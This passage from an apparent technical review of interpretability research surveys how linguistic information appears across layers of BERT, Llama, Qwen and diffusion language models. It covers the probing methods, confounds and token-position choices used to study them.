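Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labeled "toronto" as a city. Probes on higher layers labeled it as the thing the player had "smoked", and those on still higher layers relabeled it as an organization, meaning the team. The semantic role was therefore identified before the correct entity type, the reverse of the average order. In a sentence that began "china today", the early probes labeled "today" as a common noun and a date. Later probes labeled "china today" as the name of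 a broadcaster, so the part of speech changed along with the entity type, and the semantic role changed after that.

Tenney and colleagues take such cases as a sign that BERT can use high-level information to resolve low-level ambiguity, which a traditional pipeline could not do. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of probe outputs at successive layers. They did not test whether altering the semantic role in BERT's activations would also change the entity type.

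### Long spans and short spans

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part of speech, but disputed the explanation. The tasks differ in how much text they involve as well as in whether they are syntactic or semantic, and the researchers suspected that the distance a task spans explained some of the order.

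Slobodkin and colleagues defined context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that a label depends on. In the sentence about Anna, "sold" and "engine" are two words apart, while "Anna" and "she" are eight apart. As they added examples with longer contexts to the test data, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. Within the same task, examples that span more text tended to need higher layers.

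This can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose short examples have an expected layer of 2 for dependencies and 3 for named entities, and long examples have 5 and 6. Dependencies come first at either length. But if 80% of the dependency examples are long and only 20% of the entity examples are, the averages are

$$0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 5 = 4.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.8 \cdot 3 + 0.2 \cdot 6 = 3.6 ,$$

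and dependencies seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. In every range of context lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. When they compared dependencies of length nine or more with entities of length three to five, the order flipped.

To correct for this, they compared tasks under the same distribution of lengths. With $c$ for context length and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the tasks, the corrected difference is

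$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_{c} \big( \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1) .$$

NDE stands for natural direct effect, a term from causal statistics. In the invented example, it equals 1 no matter which task supplies the distribution, which restores the right order. On the real data, the correction made the gap between one pair of tasks more than fifty times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, and cut the gap between another pair by 86%, or 0.73 layers. It also reversed the order of some pairs. In a 12-layer network, shifts of that size can undermine a ranking based on small differences.

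By varying the mix of context lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. No mix of lengths could produce the other 96% or so. Context length can therefore change parts of the order, but BERT still constrains which tasks can come early or late. They tested only context length, and other factors, such as word frequency or the number of possible labels, may make more rankings possible.

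### Token positions and random seeds

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found only inconclusive evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers. Their probe, GridLoc, considers token positions as well as layers, and they compared results across training rounds and random seeds. They found patterns stronger than those associated with layer depth, and argued that layers alone do not explain well how BERT organizes linguistic knowledge.

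The random seed sets the probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If two tasks swap places in the ranking when only the seed changes, the difference between them comes from the probe's training and should not count as a property of BERT. Seed variation is most likely to affect tasks with nearly equal layer numbers, and context length also changed the ranking most among these tasks.

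Edge probing reads only the spans of interest, so a layer that appears to lack a property may hold it at another token. For example, if BERT moves information about a verb's subject to some other token, a probe confined to the verb and its subject will miss it. Hao and Linzen found that this happens with grammatical number, which had spread well beyond the subject by layer 8.

### From BERT to newer models

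Few of the early results can be compared directly with results from other models. *Holmes*, a benchmark that tests linguistic competence with linear probes on frozen models, reviews more than 270 probing studies. These studies covered over 200 tasks and 150 models, but only three models were tested on more than a fifth of the tasks, and only one task, part of speech, was tested on more than a fifth of the models. The benchmark's own comparison of over 50 models found that scores rise with model size. Architecture and instruction tuning also affect scores, especially in morphology (the forms of words) and syntax. The comparison ranks whole models, so it gives little evidence about the order in which linguistic information appears across layers.

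Edge probing is a slightly different test on a decoder than on an encoder. In "The old man the boats", only the words after "man" show that it is a verb. BERT's activation at "man" can reflect those words, but Llama's cannot, so a low score there would result from Llama's causal mask, regardless of how well the model represents verbs. A fair comparison needs labels that the preceding text already determines, or activations from a later token.

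*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used minimal pairs rather than single words. A minimal pair consists of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one detail. The study tested whether the model's activations at each layer revealed the difference. In GPT-2, an early decoder from OpenAI, the first third of the layers already captured syntactic structure. Morphology and phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning were harder to decode than syntax.

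This apparent reversal of the classical order, in which word forms come before sentence structure, depends on what the label "morphology" covers. A minimal pair for morphology may test whether a verb agrees with a subject several words away, which takes more than recognizing the ending "-s". The position of a task in BERT similarly depended on the length of its examples.

### Word forms and word identity in 25 models

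In the broadest test on recent models, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama and Qwen2.5. They tested six of the modern models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The texts came from annotated collections in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

They tested two properties of a word. The lemma is its dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" share one. Inflection is its grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" have in common. At each layer Li and Subramani took the activation of the word's last token and trained separate probes for lemma and inflection, both linear ones and small nonlinear networks. The linear probes gave these accuracies on English, in percent, at different depths of the network:

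| Model | Inflection: start | middle | end | Lemma: start | middle | three quarters | end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 92.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 8B, base | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
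| Llama 8B, instruct | 91.3 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 91.5 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 81.0 | 78.1 |

Inflection was linearly decodable at every depth in every model, and nonlinear probes did no better. The lemma became harder to decode in later layers, much more so in the encoders. Lemma accuracy fell from 91% to 31% in DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, while it stayed near 75% or above in the Llama and Qwen models in the table. The decline was also less regular in the recent decoders. Every Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 model in the study had higher lemma accuracy at three quarters of the depth than halfway through.

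The pattern held across languages, though its strength varied. In Turkish, which expresses much of its grammar through chains of suffixes, lemma accuracy fell from 95% to 25%, while in Russian it ended between 60% and 80%. In OLMo-2 7B, probes recovered lemmas more accurately from early pretraining checkpoints than from later ones, but accuracy on inflection hardly changed.

Instruction tuning made little difference. Across the six pairs and five depths that Li and Subramani report, base and instruct versions never differ by more than two percentage points on inflection or six on lemma. This is good evidence that post-training preserves information about these basic properties of words. The evidence does not cover chat models in normal use, because the models read sentences from the annotated collections rather than conversations, and the largest had 8 billion parameters.

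High accuracy on lemmas in the first layers shows mainly that a probe can identify the word. In Llama 8B, selectivity for lemmas (the margin over random labels) was only 0 to 15 points, and it was lowest at the very start, where accuracy was highest. Selectivity for inflection was about 4 points at the start and close to 50 from a quarter of the way through the model onward, so the probes in those later layers had learned a pattern that many words share.

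### What the inflection results say about order

A pipeline would process inflection early and then pass it on. In Llama 8B, accuracy on inflection rose from 91.2% to 97.1% in the first quarter of the network and then barely changed. The expected layer counts only improvements, so it would place inflection early, where the information becomes available. This is consistent with a separate probe on each layer detecting inflection throughout the network, because the information remains available after that point.

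An early expected layer doesn't mean that later layers have lost the information. Later layers can also contain information that the model no longer needs, as Lasri and colleagues showed for grammatical number in BERT.

Li and Subramani also tried to change inflection by steering. For each grammatical form $f$ they computed

$$v_f = m_f - \lambda \, \bar{m}_{\text{other}} ,$$

where $m_f$ is the average activation of words in that form, $\bar{m}_{\text{other}}$ is the mean of the same averages for all the other forms, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the second term. They added this vector to the activations of 1,000 test words and checked whether the linear probe changed its answer. In most models it did so 98% to 100% of the time, at every depth.

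In the abstract of its published version, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that steering works less well in the middle layers of models that strongly compress their activations there, even though probes still succeed. In a compressed layer, one or two directions account for nearly all the variation between activations. The detailed steering results support this claim only weakly. The one exception the paper names is DeBERTa-v3-Large, where steering suddenly became less effective at about three quarters of the depth.

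Even the successful cases provide little evidence about behaviour, because a large enough push toward one group of words will usually change a linear probe's prediction. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured changes in the probe's predictions, not in the model's output. It is still unknown whether a steered Llama would write "walked" where it would otherwise have written "walks".

The paper is also weaker support for the classical order than one of its earlier abstracts suggested. In the October 2025 preprint's abstract, Li and Subramani claimed that modern models keep the full sequence, over eight tasks. They dropped this claim from the abstract published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. That abstract and the experiments in the current text cover only lexical identity and inflection, so they do not establish that Llama follows the pipeline from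 parts of speech to coreference.

### The early-to-late trend and the strict pipeline

A coarse trend is well supported in BERT, with information about single words available almost at once and information that depends on wider context tending to appear in later layers. This order follows partly from the design of any transformer. At layer 0 the vector for "she" is identical in every sentence, so a probe there has no context for identifying who "she" is. Context enters through the attention layers above. But a single attention layer can connect words at any distance within the context window, so BERT's continued improvement at coreference over many layers reflects what it learned as well as its design.

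The trend probably carries over to chat models, since they also build up context layer by layer. Li and Subramani confirm that word-level properties are available early in instruction-tuned models, but they tested only those properties. For names, semantic roles and coreference, the evidence for a particular order still comes mainly from BERT.

Even where the trend holds, the exact layer where a type of information appears depends on how researchers obtain a word's activation. They can give the model the word on its own, take the activation from one sentence, or average activations over many sentences. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one context, so it favours properties that the word always has. Two studies of the same model may place the same aspect of meaning at different layers if only one of them averages.

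The strict pipeline is a much stronger claim, and the evidence does not support it even for BERT. It requires a stable order of steps, each using the results of the one before. Tenney and colleagues found sentences in which the order ran backwards, and Slobodkin and colleagues changed the average order by choosing different examples. None of the edge-probing experiments tested whether one step depends on another, because the probes read activations without altering them.

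To test whether BERT computes semantic roles from part of speech, a researcher could erase part of speech from its activations at layer 5, let the network continue, and measure whether a probe for semantic roles at layer 15 gets worse. To count as evidence, the drop would have to be clearly larger than after a control erasure that removes as much variance. If the probe did just as well as before, BERT would not be computing semantic roles from the part-of-speech information at layer 5, even if part of speech regularly becomes decodable first. The same experiment would work on a Llama chat model, provided the words that determine each label come before the token that the probe reads.

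## How masking and next-token training shape a token's activation

In the sentence "The author admired the teacher", when training selects the position of "author" for prediction, BERT is trained to predict "author" from its last-layer activation there. A decoder is trained to predict the next word, "admired", from its last-layer activation at the same position. Training therefore pushes different information into the two activations. For that reason alone, a probe for the word's own properties could do worse on the decoder's last layer, even if the decoder handles grammar well.

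### Losing a token and rebuilding it

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested the effect of the objective directly. They trained three small transformers with the same architecture, training text and initial weights. Each had six layers and activations of 512 numbers. One learned next-token prediction, another learned masked-language modelling, and the third was the encoder half of a translation model.

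The researchers start by observing that an activation serves two purposes. It helps predict the output at its own position, and other tokens draw on it through attention. After the last layer of a language model, only the first purpose remains, because no attention layer follows.

To find out how much of the current token survives at each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the token $x$ and its activation. This is the number of bits that the activation reveals about the token. Nearly every activation is unique, so they could not simply count how often each one occurs with each token. Instead they took the 1,000 most frequent tokens, collected 5 million occurrences of them at each layer, and sorted the activations into 10,000 clusters. With the cluster number $c$ in place of the activation, the estimate is

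$$I(x;c) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} .$$

Suppose "is" and "was" were the only two words and were equally common. If each cluster held only one of them, the cluster would identify the word, and the mutual information between cluster and word would be 1 bit. If half of the clusters held three occurrences of "is" for each "was", and the other half held the reverse, the mutual information would be 0.19 bits. If every cluster held an even mixture, it would be zero.

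In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from the lower layers to the higher ones. In the masked model it also fell at first, but it recovered in the top two layers. The translation encoder lost much less. A single activation can gain information about the text because attention brings it in from other positions, although a layer as a whole can't, since it computes everything from the layer below.

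In this test of the masked model, the input token and the correct output were the same word. To tell them apart, Voita and colleagues also looked at positions where a random token had replaced the original. There, information about the replacement fell from layer to layer while information about the original rose. In the next-token model, information about the current token similarly fell while information about the next token rose.

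Estimates of mutual information are unreliable for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, as the researchers acknowledge, so they also ran a simpler test. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, then counted how many of an activation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves looked very similar to those from the mutual information estimates. Grammatical information followed the same course in the next-token model. The model first built up information about how a word combines with the text on its left, then lost it while forming information about what would come on the right.

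The next-token model also had a causal mask, so comparing it with the masked model changes attention and objective together. The translation encoder is a better control. It attends to both sides, as the masked model does, but it doesn't rebuild the token in its top layers. Two-sided attention is therefore not enough to produce the recovery, and the objective is the likely cause. (The masked model trained for a million steps and the others until they converged, which leaves some room for doubt.)

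Another difference between the models came from the noise that masked-language modelling adds to the training text. Rare tokens had an extreme influence on other tokens at every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. This extreme influence disappeared when Voita and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens while training the next-token and translation models.

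Li and Subramani's results seem to show the opposite. The dictionary form of a word became steadily harder to decode through BERT's last layer, and stayed much easier to decode in Llama. The two studies measured different things, since Li and Subramani trained linear probes on dictionary forms and the other study clustered frequent tokens. BERT also applies a small transformation between its last layer and its word-prediction matrix, so part of the rebuilding could happen there. Even so, a researcher can't assume that every masked model recovers the token in its last layers, or that every large decoder loses most of it.

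### A dip in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, looked at the activations of a whole text at once and asked how many directions they spread over. Put the $N$ activations of a text into a matrix $Z$, one per row, and compute $K = ZZ^{\top}$, which contains the dot product of every pair. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, the share of the total squared length that lies along direction $i$ is $p_i = \lambda_i / \mathrm{tr}(K)$. The matrix-based entropy of order $\alpha$ is

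$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^{\,\alpha} .$$

Skean and colleagues typically use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Two tokens with activations of two numbers are enough to see how it behaves:

| Activations | Shares | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 bit |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
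| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 100/101 and 1/101 | 0.08 bits |

Entropy is low in the second row because the activations are identical, and in the third row because one activation is much longer than the other. A probe could still easily tell the two tokens in the third row apart.

On Wikipedia text, BERT-base kept high entropy across its layers, while entropy in Pythia, a family of decoders built for studying training, dropped sharply in the middle layers. The drop was larger in bigger Pythia models and grew as training went on. Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective, suggesting that a model trained to predict the next token filters out non-local detail in its middle layers.

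To support this explanation, they compared image models. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from earlier ones, had a similar dip, while the models without an autoregressive objective did not. Mamba supports the explanation less well. It is also trained on next-token prediction, but it passes a running summary along the text instead of using attention. Its curve was much flatter than Pythia's, so next-token prediction alone doesn't seem to produce a deep dip.

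Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced most of the dip to a single token. In the middle layers of many decoders, the activation of the first token becomes enormous. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other activations. The largest share then satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R} .$$

If the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 500 others, at least 99.95% of the total squared length lies along one direction, and the entropy is close to zero whichever directions the other 500 point in. The third row of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

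They tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by stopping the feed-forward part of the first layer from adding anything to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to its usual 0.02. Some models, such as Pythia 410M, develop the large activation in several stages, and in those models they had to remove every stage. This result makes the dip in entropy weak evidence that middle layers discard information about ordinary words.

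### Which layer and module to probe

Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer is. They turned texts into single vectors and used these in 32 tasks, such as classifying reviews, grouping articles by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through.

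Middle layers did well in BERT too, whose entropy hardly dips, so the dip can't be the whole reason for their success. A simpler explanation that fits both kinds of model is that the last layers prepare the prediction of a particular token, while most of these tasks depend on the meaning of the whole text.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, asked which part of a layer to read as well as which layer. After the attention part has added its output to the residual stream, most recent decoders rescale the activation before the feed-forward part uses it. The researchers call this step the second normalization. They probed it and seven other points in every layer of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Average accuracies for four of the models, in percent, were:

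| Model | Stream, last layer | Stream, 60% depth | Second normalization, 60% depth | Best point found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer gained only about half a point on average across the nine models, and made the smallest Llama worse. Reading the second normalization at that depth gained 2.44 points. That was 86% of the largest gain available, compared with 39.3% for the best residual stream layer chosen separately for each model.

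Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% rule after seeing the results on the same tasks, so the gain on a new model or task may be smaller. The advantage of the normalized activation may also come partly from the probe, because a regularized probe is sensitive to the scale of its inputs and normalization evens out the lengths of the activations. Either way, two studies of the same layer can get different accuracies because one probes the residual stream and the other probes the normalized copy.

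The researchers excluded special tokens, including the one at the start of the text, from their averages. Middle layers still did best, so their advantage doesn't depend on including the first token's enormous activation in the average. That activation could still affect the results indirectly, through attention. The tasks concern whole texts, and the grammatical number of a single noun may be easiest to read elsewhere.

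### Telling the objective from the attention pattern

BERT and Pythia differ in both objective and attention, and the two are hard to separate because a causal mask is closely tied to next-token prediction. Researchers have tried several other comparisons. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) studies chat models that generate text with two-sided attention. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines versions of Llama to which other researchers had added two-sided attention. The table below lists what differs between the models in each comparison.

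| Comparison | Attention | Objective | Starting weights | Other differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voita and colleagues: masked model and translation encoder | same | different | same | length of training |
| Voita and colleagues: masked and next-token model | different | different | same | length of training |
| Skean and colleagues: BERT and Pythia | different | different | unrelated | data, size, recipe |
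| Weller and colleagues: Ettin encoder and decoder | different | different | both from scratch | almost none |
| Goel and colleagues: LLaDA and Qwen2.5 | different | different | unrelated | data, number of layers, recipe |
| Goel and colleagues: Dream and Qwen2.5 | different | different | Dream starts from Qwen2.5 | further training |
| Feng and colleagues: two-sided and ordinary Llama | different | different | two-sided model starts from a Llama | further training |

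Only the first comparison varies the objective while keeping attention the same, and none varies attention alone. Researchers could fill that gap by training a model with a causal mask to restore hidden tokens from the text on their left, then comparing it with an ordinary masked model trained on the same data. Comparing the same causal model with a next-token decoder would isolate the effect of the objective.

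### Switching the objective late in training

Weller and colleagues tested how far extra training can convert decoders into encoders and encoders into decoders. They trained finished Ettin decoders to restore masked tokens and finished Ettin encoders to predict the next token, in most cases on 50 billion more tokens. An encoder with 400 million parameters still did better on natural language inference than a converted decoder with a billion parameters. Models that had started as decoders remained better at generative tasks.

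The effects of the first objective therefore last through a good deal of further training. But 50 billion tokens is only about 2.5% of what these models had already processed, and the billion-parameter model had a shortened version of the extra training, so a longer conversion might close the gap. The results are also task scores, which don't measure what the activations contain. Weller's team released more than 200 checkpoints and the training data, so others could probe both models in a pair at every stage.

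The converted decoders still predicted each masked word from the activation of the token before it, as in next-token prediction, whereas BERT uses the activation at the masked position. In the example at the start of this section, they would still have to predict "admired" from the activation at "author". If masked models rebuild their tokens because they predict words at their own positions, this kind of conversion would not train a decoder to do the same.

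### Chat models that fill in masks

A masked diffusion model generates text by restoring masked tokens. During training, a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of a text to mask, and the model learns to restore the masked tokens. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, writes the quantity to minimize as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,m} \sum_{i:\,m_i = 1} \log P(x_i \mid \tilde{x}, t),$$

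where $m_i = 1$ marks a masked position and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the masks in it. BERT's objective is similar, but BERT's training always picks 15% of the tokens, while here the share can be anything up to the whole text. To generate an answer, the model starts from a row of mask tokens and fills them in over many steps, usually the ones it predicts most confidently first.

LLaDA is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch and then tuned it to follow instructions. It attends to the tokens on both sides of a position, as BERT does, but it also answers questions like Llama. Dream-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary decoder.

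Goel and colleagues compared these three models by measuring how much each layer turns a token's activation. For token $i$ and layer $\ell$ they computed the cosine similarity

$$\frac{h_\ell^{(i)} \cdot h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}}{\lVert h_\ell^{(i)} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell+1}^{(i)} \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the direction stays the same. In LLaDA it stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13, and the larger changes came later. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. Neither did Dream, whose curve followed that of Qwen2.5 closely in spite of the diffusion training. The activations of neighbouring tokens gave the same grouping. They were similar to each other in LLaDA's early layers, while in Dream and Qwen2.5 they changed substantially with each new token at every depth.

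A cosine of 0.95 sounds like almost no change, but it leaves a component at right angles to the old activation that is about 31% as long as the new one. That is enough to carry a property a probe could find. The researchers therefore also tested whether the models need these layers. They skipped the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and let the activation pass straight through. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned models had these accuracies in percent:

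| Layers skipped | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79 | 80 | 62 |
| 2 | 75 | 73 | 51 |
| 4 | 74 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 | 74 | 3 | 4 |

LLaDA has 32 layers and the other two have 28, so skipping the same number of layers removes a slightly smaller share of LLaDA. This difference is far too small to explain the results.

Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's redundant early layers to the diffusion objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in attention, training data and recipe, so comparing them does not isolate the objective's effect. Dream was also trained with the diffusion objective, yet it resembles Qwen2.5, so adding this objective to a finished decoder is not enough to produce LLaDA's pattern. The starting weights, the amount of diffusion training, or both also matter. The researchers knew of no other openly available diffusion model that was trained from scratch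 and comparable to ordinary decoders, so an unusual choice by LLaDA's developers could account for the difference.

The researchers also suggest that diffusion training partly reorganized Dream, because the base version held up better than Qwen2.5 when four or six layers were skipped. But they compared base Dream with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. With four layers skipped, the instruction-tuned Dream did worse than Qwen2.5 on all four benchmarks.

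In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) provide better evidence for a partial reorganization. They traced which parts of the network mattered for four tasks in two 7-billion-parameter decoders and in the diffusion models made from them. The diffusion models largely kept the decoders' pathways when the answer depended mainly on the preceding text, but the important computation moved toward earlier layers when the answer depended on constraints across the whole text. An average over all tokens and prompts, like the cosine curves for Dream, can easily miss a change that affects only some tasks.

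A smaller experiment by Vicentino removes some of the other differences by training a next-token model and a diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for the same number of steps. Nearly all the next-token model's stories began with the word "Once", while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique opening. However, the diffusion model had 31.6% more parameters, and Vicentino compared only the training and the generated text. Comparing activations from such a pair would test the combined effect of the objective and attention better than comparing LLaDA with Qwen2.5.

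Anyone who probes a diffusion model also has to choose how much of the text to mask. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on LLaDA's activations at masked tokens to detect major errors in machine translations. The probes scored 0.659 with 10% of the tokens masked and 0.523 with 90% masked, where 0.5 is chance. The same layer can therefore appear to contain a property or to lack it, depending on the masking rate.

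### Llama with two-sided attention

Feng and colleagues tested models made with LLM2Vec, a method that removes the causal mask from a decoder and trains it to restore masked tokens. The model predicts each masked token from the activation one position earlier, as in next-token training. Some versions then get contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart.

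One of the tests used sentences of five words, with the subject second, the verb third and the object last. A small nonlinear probe had to decide whether the subject was animate, a person or an animal, from the last-layer activation of a single word. The accuracies in percent for Sheared-Llama, a Llama model that researchers cut down to 1.3 billion parameters, were:

| Model | First word | Subject | Verb | Fourth word | Object |
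| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 94.2 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama, causal | 54.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Llama, two-sided | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama, two-sided and contrastive | 99.5 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.7 |

The first word comes before the subject, so in the causal model the probe on the first word's activation does little better than guessing. Two-sided attention raises its accuracy to 97.6%. This gain requires the change in attention, because no training objective could put information about later words into that activation under a causal mask.

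At the same time, information about the subject became harder to decode from the words that follow it. At the object, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 76.6%. The larger Llama 2 showed a smaller loss, although its two-sided models started from the chat version and were compared with the base version. Contrastive training recovered most of the lost accuracy in both models without restoring the mask. A model with two-sided attention can therefore still carry good information about earlier words, and the loss must depend at least partly on how the converted model was trained.

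All of these activations come from the last layer, where the training objective acts most directly. The information about the subject may have remained in the middle layers throughout, and probing those layers could settle this. The loss was also visible in other tasks. After conversion, Sheared-Llama's accuracy at telling whether a verb describes an action with a natural end point fell from 82.4% to 76.5%. Contrastive training brought it back to about 83%. The original causal model had matched BERT on this task without access to the words after the verb.

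Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of activations in two LLM2Vec models made from Llama 3 8B, both with bidirectional attention. The one with unsupervised contrastive training had higher entropy than the original Llama, and the one with an additional supervised stage had lower entropy. Attention pattern alone therefore doesn't determine how widely a model's activations spread.

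## Which token to read, from the classification token to the generated answer

A BERT classifier can compute its label from the classification token at the start of the input because that token's activation draws on the whole text. In a decoder, a token in that place would have the same activation for every text. A researcher probing a chat model therefore has to read some other position, and the choice of position can change what she finds in a given layer.

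### "The bank was steep"

A bank can be the side of a river or a place that keeps money. "The bank was steep." and "The bank was closed." are identical up to the last word, so that word has to settle which meaning is more likely. The activations of the two sentences can differ at these points:

| Token | BERT | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | from the first layer on | never |
| bank | from the first layer on | never |
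| was | from the first layer on | never |
| steep / closed | from the initial word vector on | from the initial word vector on |
| full stop | from the first layer on | from the first layer on |

Llama's activation at "bank" depends only on "The bank", so it is the same in both sentences. It may contain an expectation, perhaps that banks usually have to do with money, but a probe at "bank" would be right exactly half the time on pairs like this one, at any layer and in a model of any size. The model might still distinguish the two meanings at "steep" or at the full stop. Feng and colleagues' probe on the first word of a sentence had the same limit in the causal Llama.

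Earlier text can remove this limit. If the previous sentence is "We climbed up from the river", Llama's activation at "bank" can already reflect the right meaning. If the prompt contains the sentence twice, the second "bank" can attend to the first "steep".

The order of text and question matters for the same reason. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) point out in *Lend Me Your Eyes* that when a question follows a text, the causal mask keeps the text's activations the same for every question. The question can only change how later tokens attend to the text. To test whether an instruction affects how a model processes a document, a researcher must therefore put the instruction first.

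### From the user's message to the reply

Averaging the activations of all the input tokens avoids having to choose one, but in a decoder the average can include tokens that come too early to reflect the meaning being probed. In "The bank was steep.", only "steep" and the period can reflect which meaning of "bank" is intended, because a decoder computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it. If the meaning shifts each of those two activations by a vector $v$, the average over all five tokens shifts by $\tfrac{2}{5}v$. In a message of 200 tokens where only the last ten come late enough, the average shifts by $\tfrac{1}{20}v$. A probe may still detect a shift that small, but a low score could be due to the averaging.

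The last token of the user's message is the nearest equivalent of BERT's classification token because it can draw on the entire message, but the model may not have moved the relevant information there. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises probes that read the truth of "Boston is in the US." from the full stop, because this method assumes that the model carries the information to the end. It recommends reading the position where the statement becomes complete. It also reports that existing probes confidently label tokens as true or false before there is a complete statement to judge.

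The chat template adds marker tokens after the user's message. These are the same in every conversation, so any difference in their activations between conversations must come from earlier tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template, and found that the first encodes whether the request is harmful and the second whether the model will refuse it. If the model is about to comply with a harmful request, someone who reads only the template token could wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded the request as harmful.

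*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotion probe readings at the end of the user's turn correlated at only 0.11 with readings at the colon that introduces the assistant's reply, although the two positions are almost next to each other. This is probably because the probes pick up the user's emotion at the first position and the assistant's at the second.

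The last token of the prompt is also where the model computes the first word of its reply. The late-layer activations at that token therefore contain a lot of information about that word, and perhaps little about a conclusion 200 tokens later. Probing the generated tokens gets closer to the conclusion. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that the signal of whether an answer is correct is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the tokens that state the answer. If a reply is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", a probe would read the activations at "Canberra". Finding the answer's position takes an extra step because it varies between replies.

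### Commas, full stops and line breaks

Decoders often store information about the preceding text at punctuation marks, even though these have hardly any meaning of their own. The best causal evidence comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), which used stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. At the end of each story, Pythia-2.8B had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences and measured how much less the model favored the correct mood. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't attend elsewhere.

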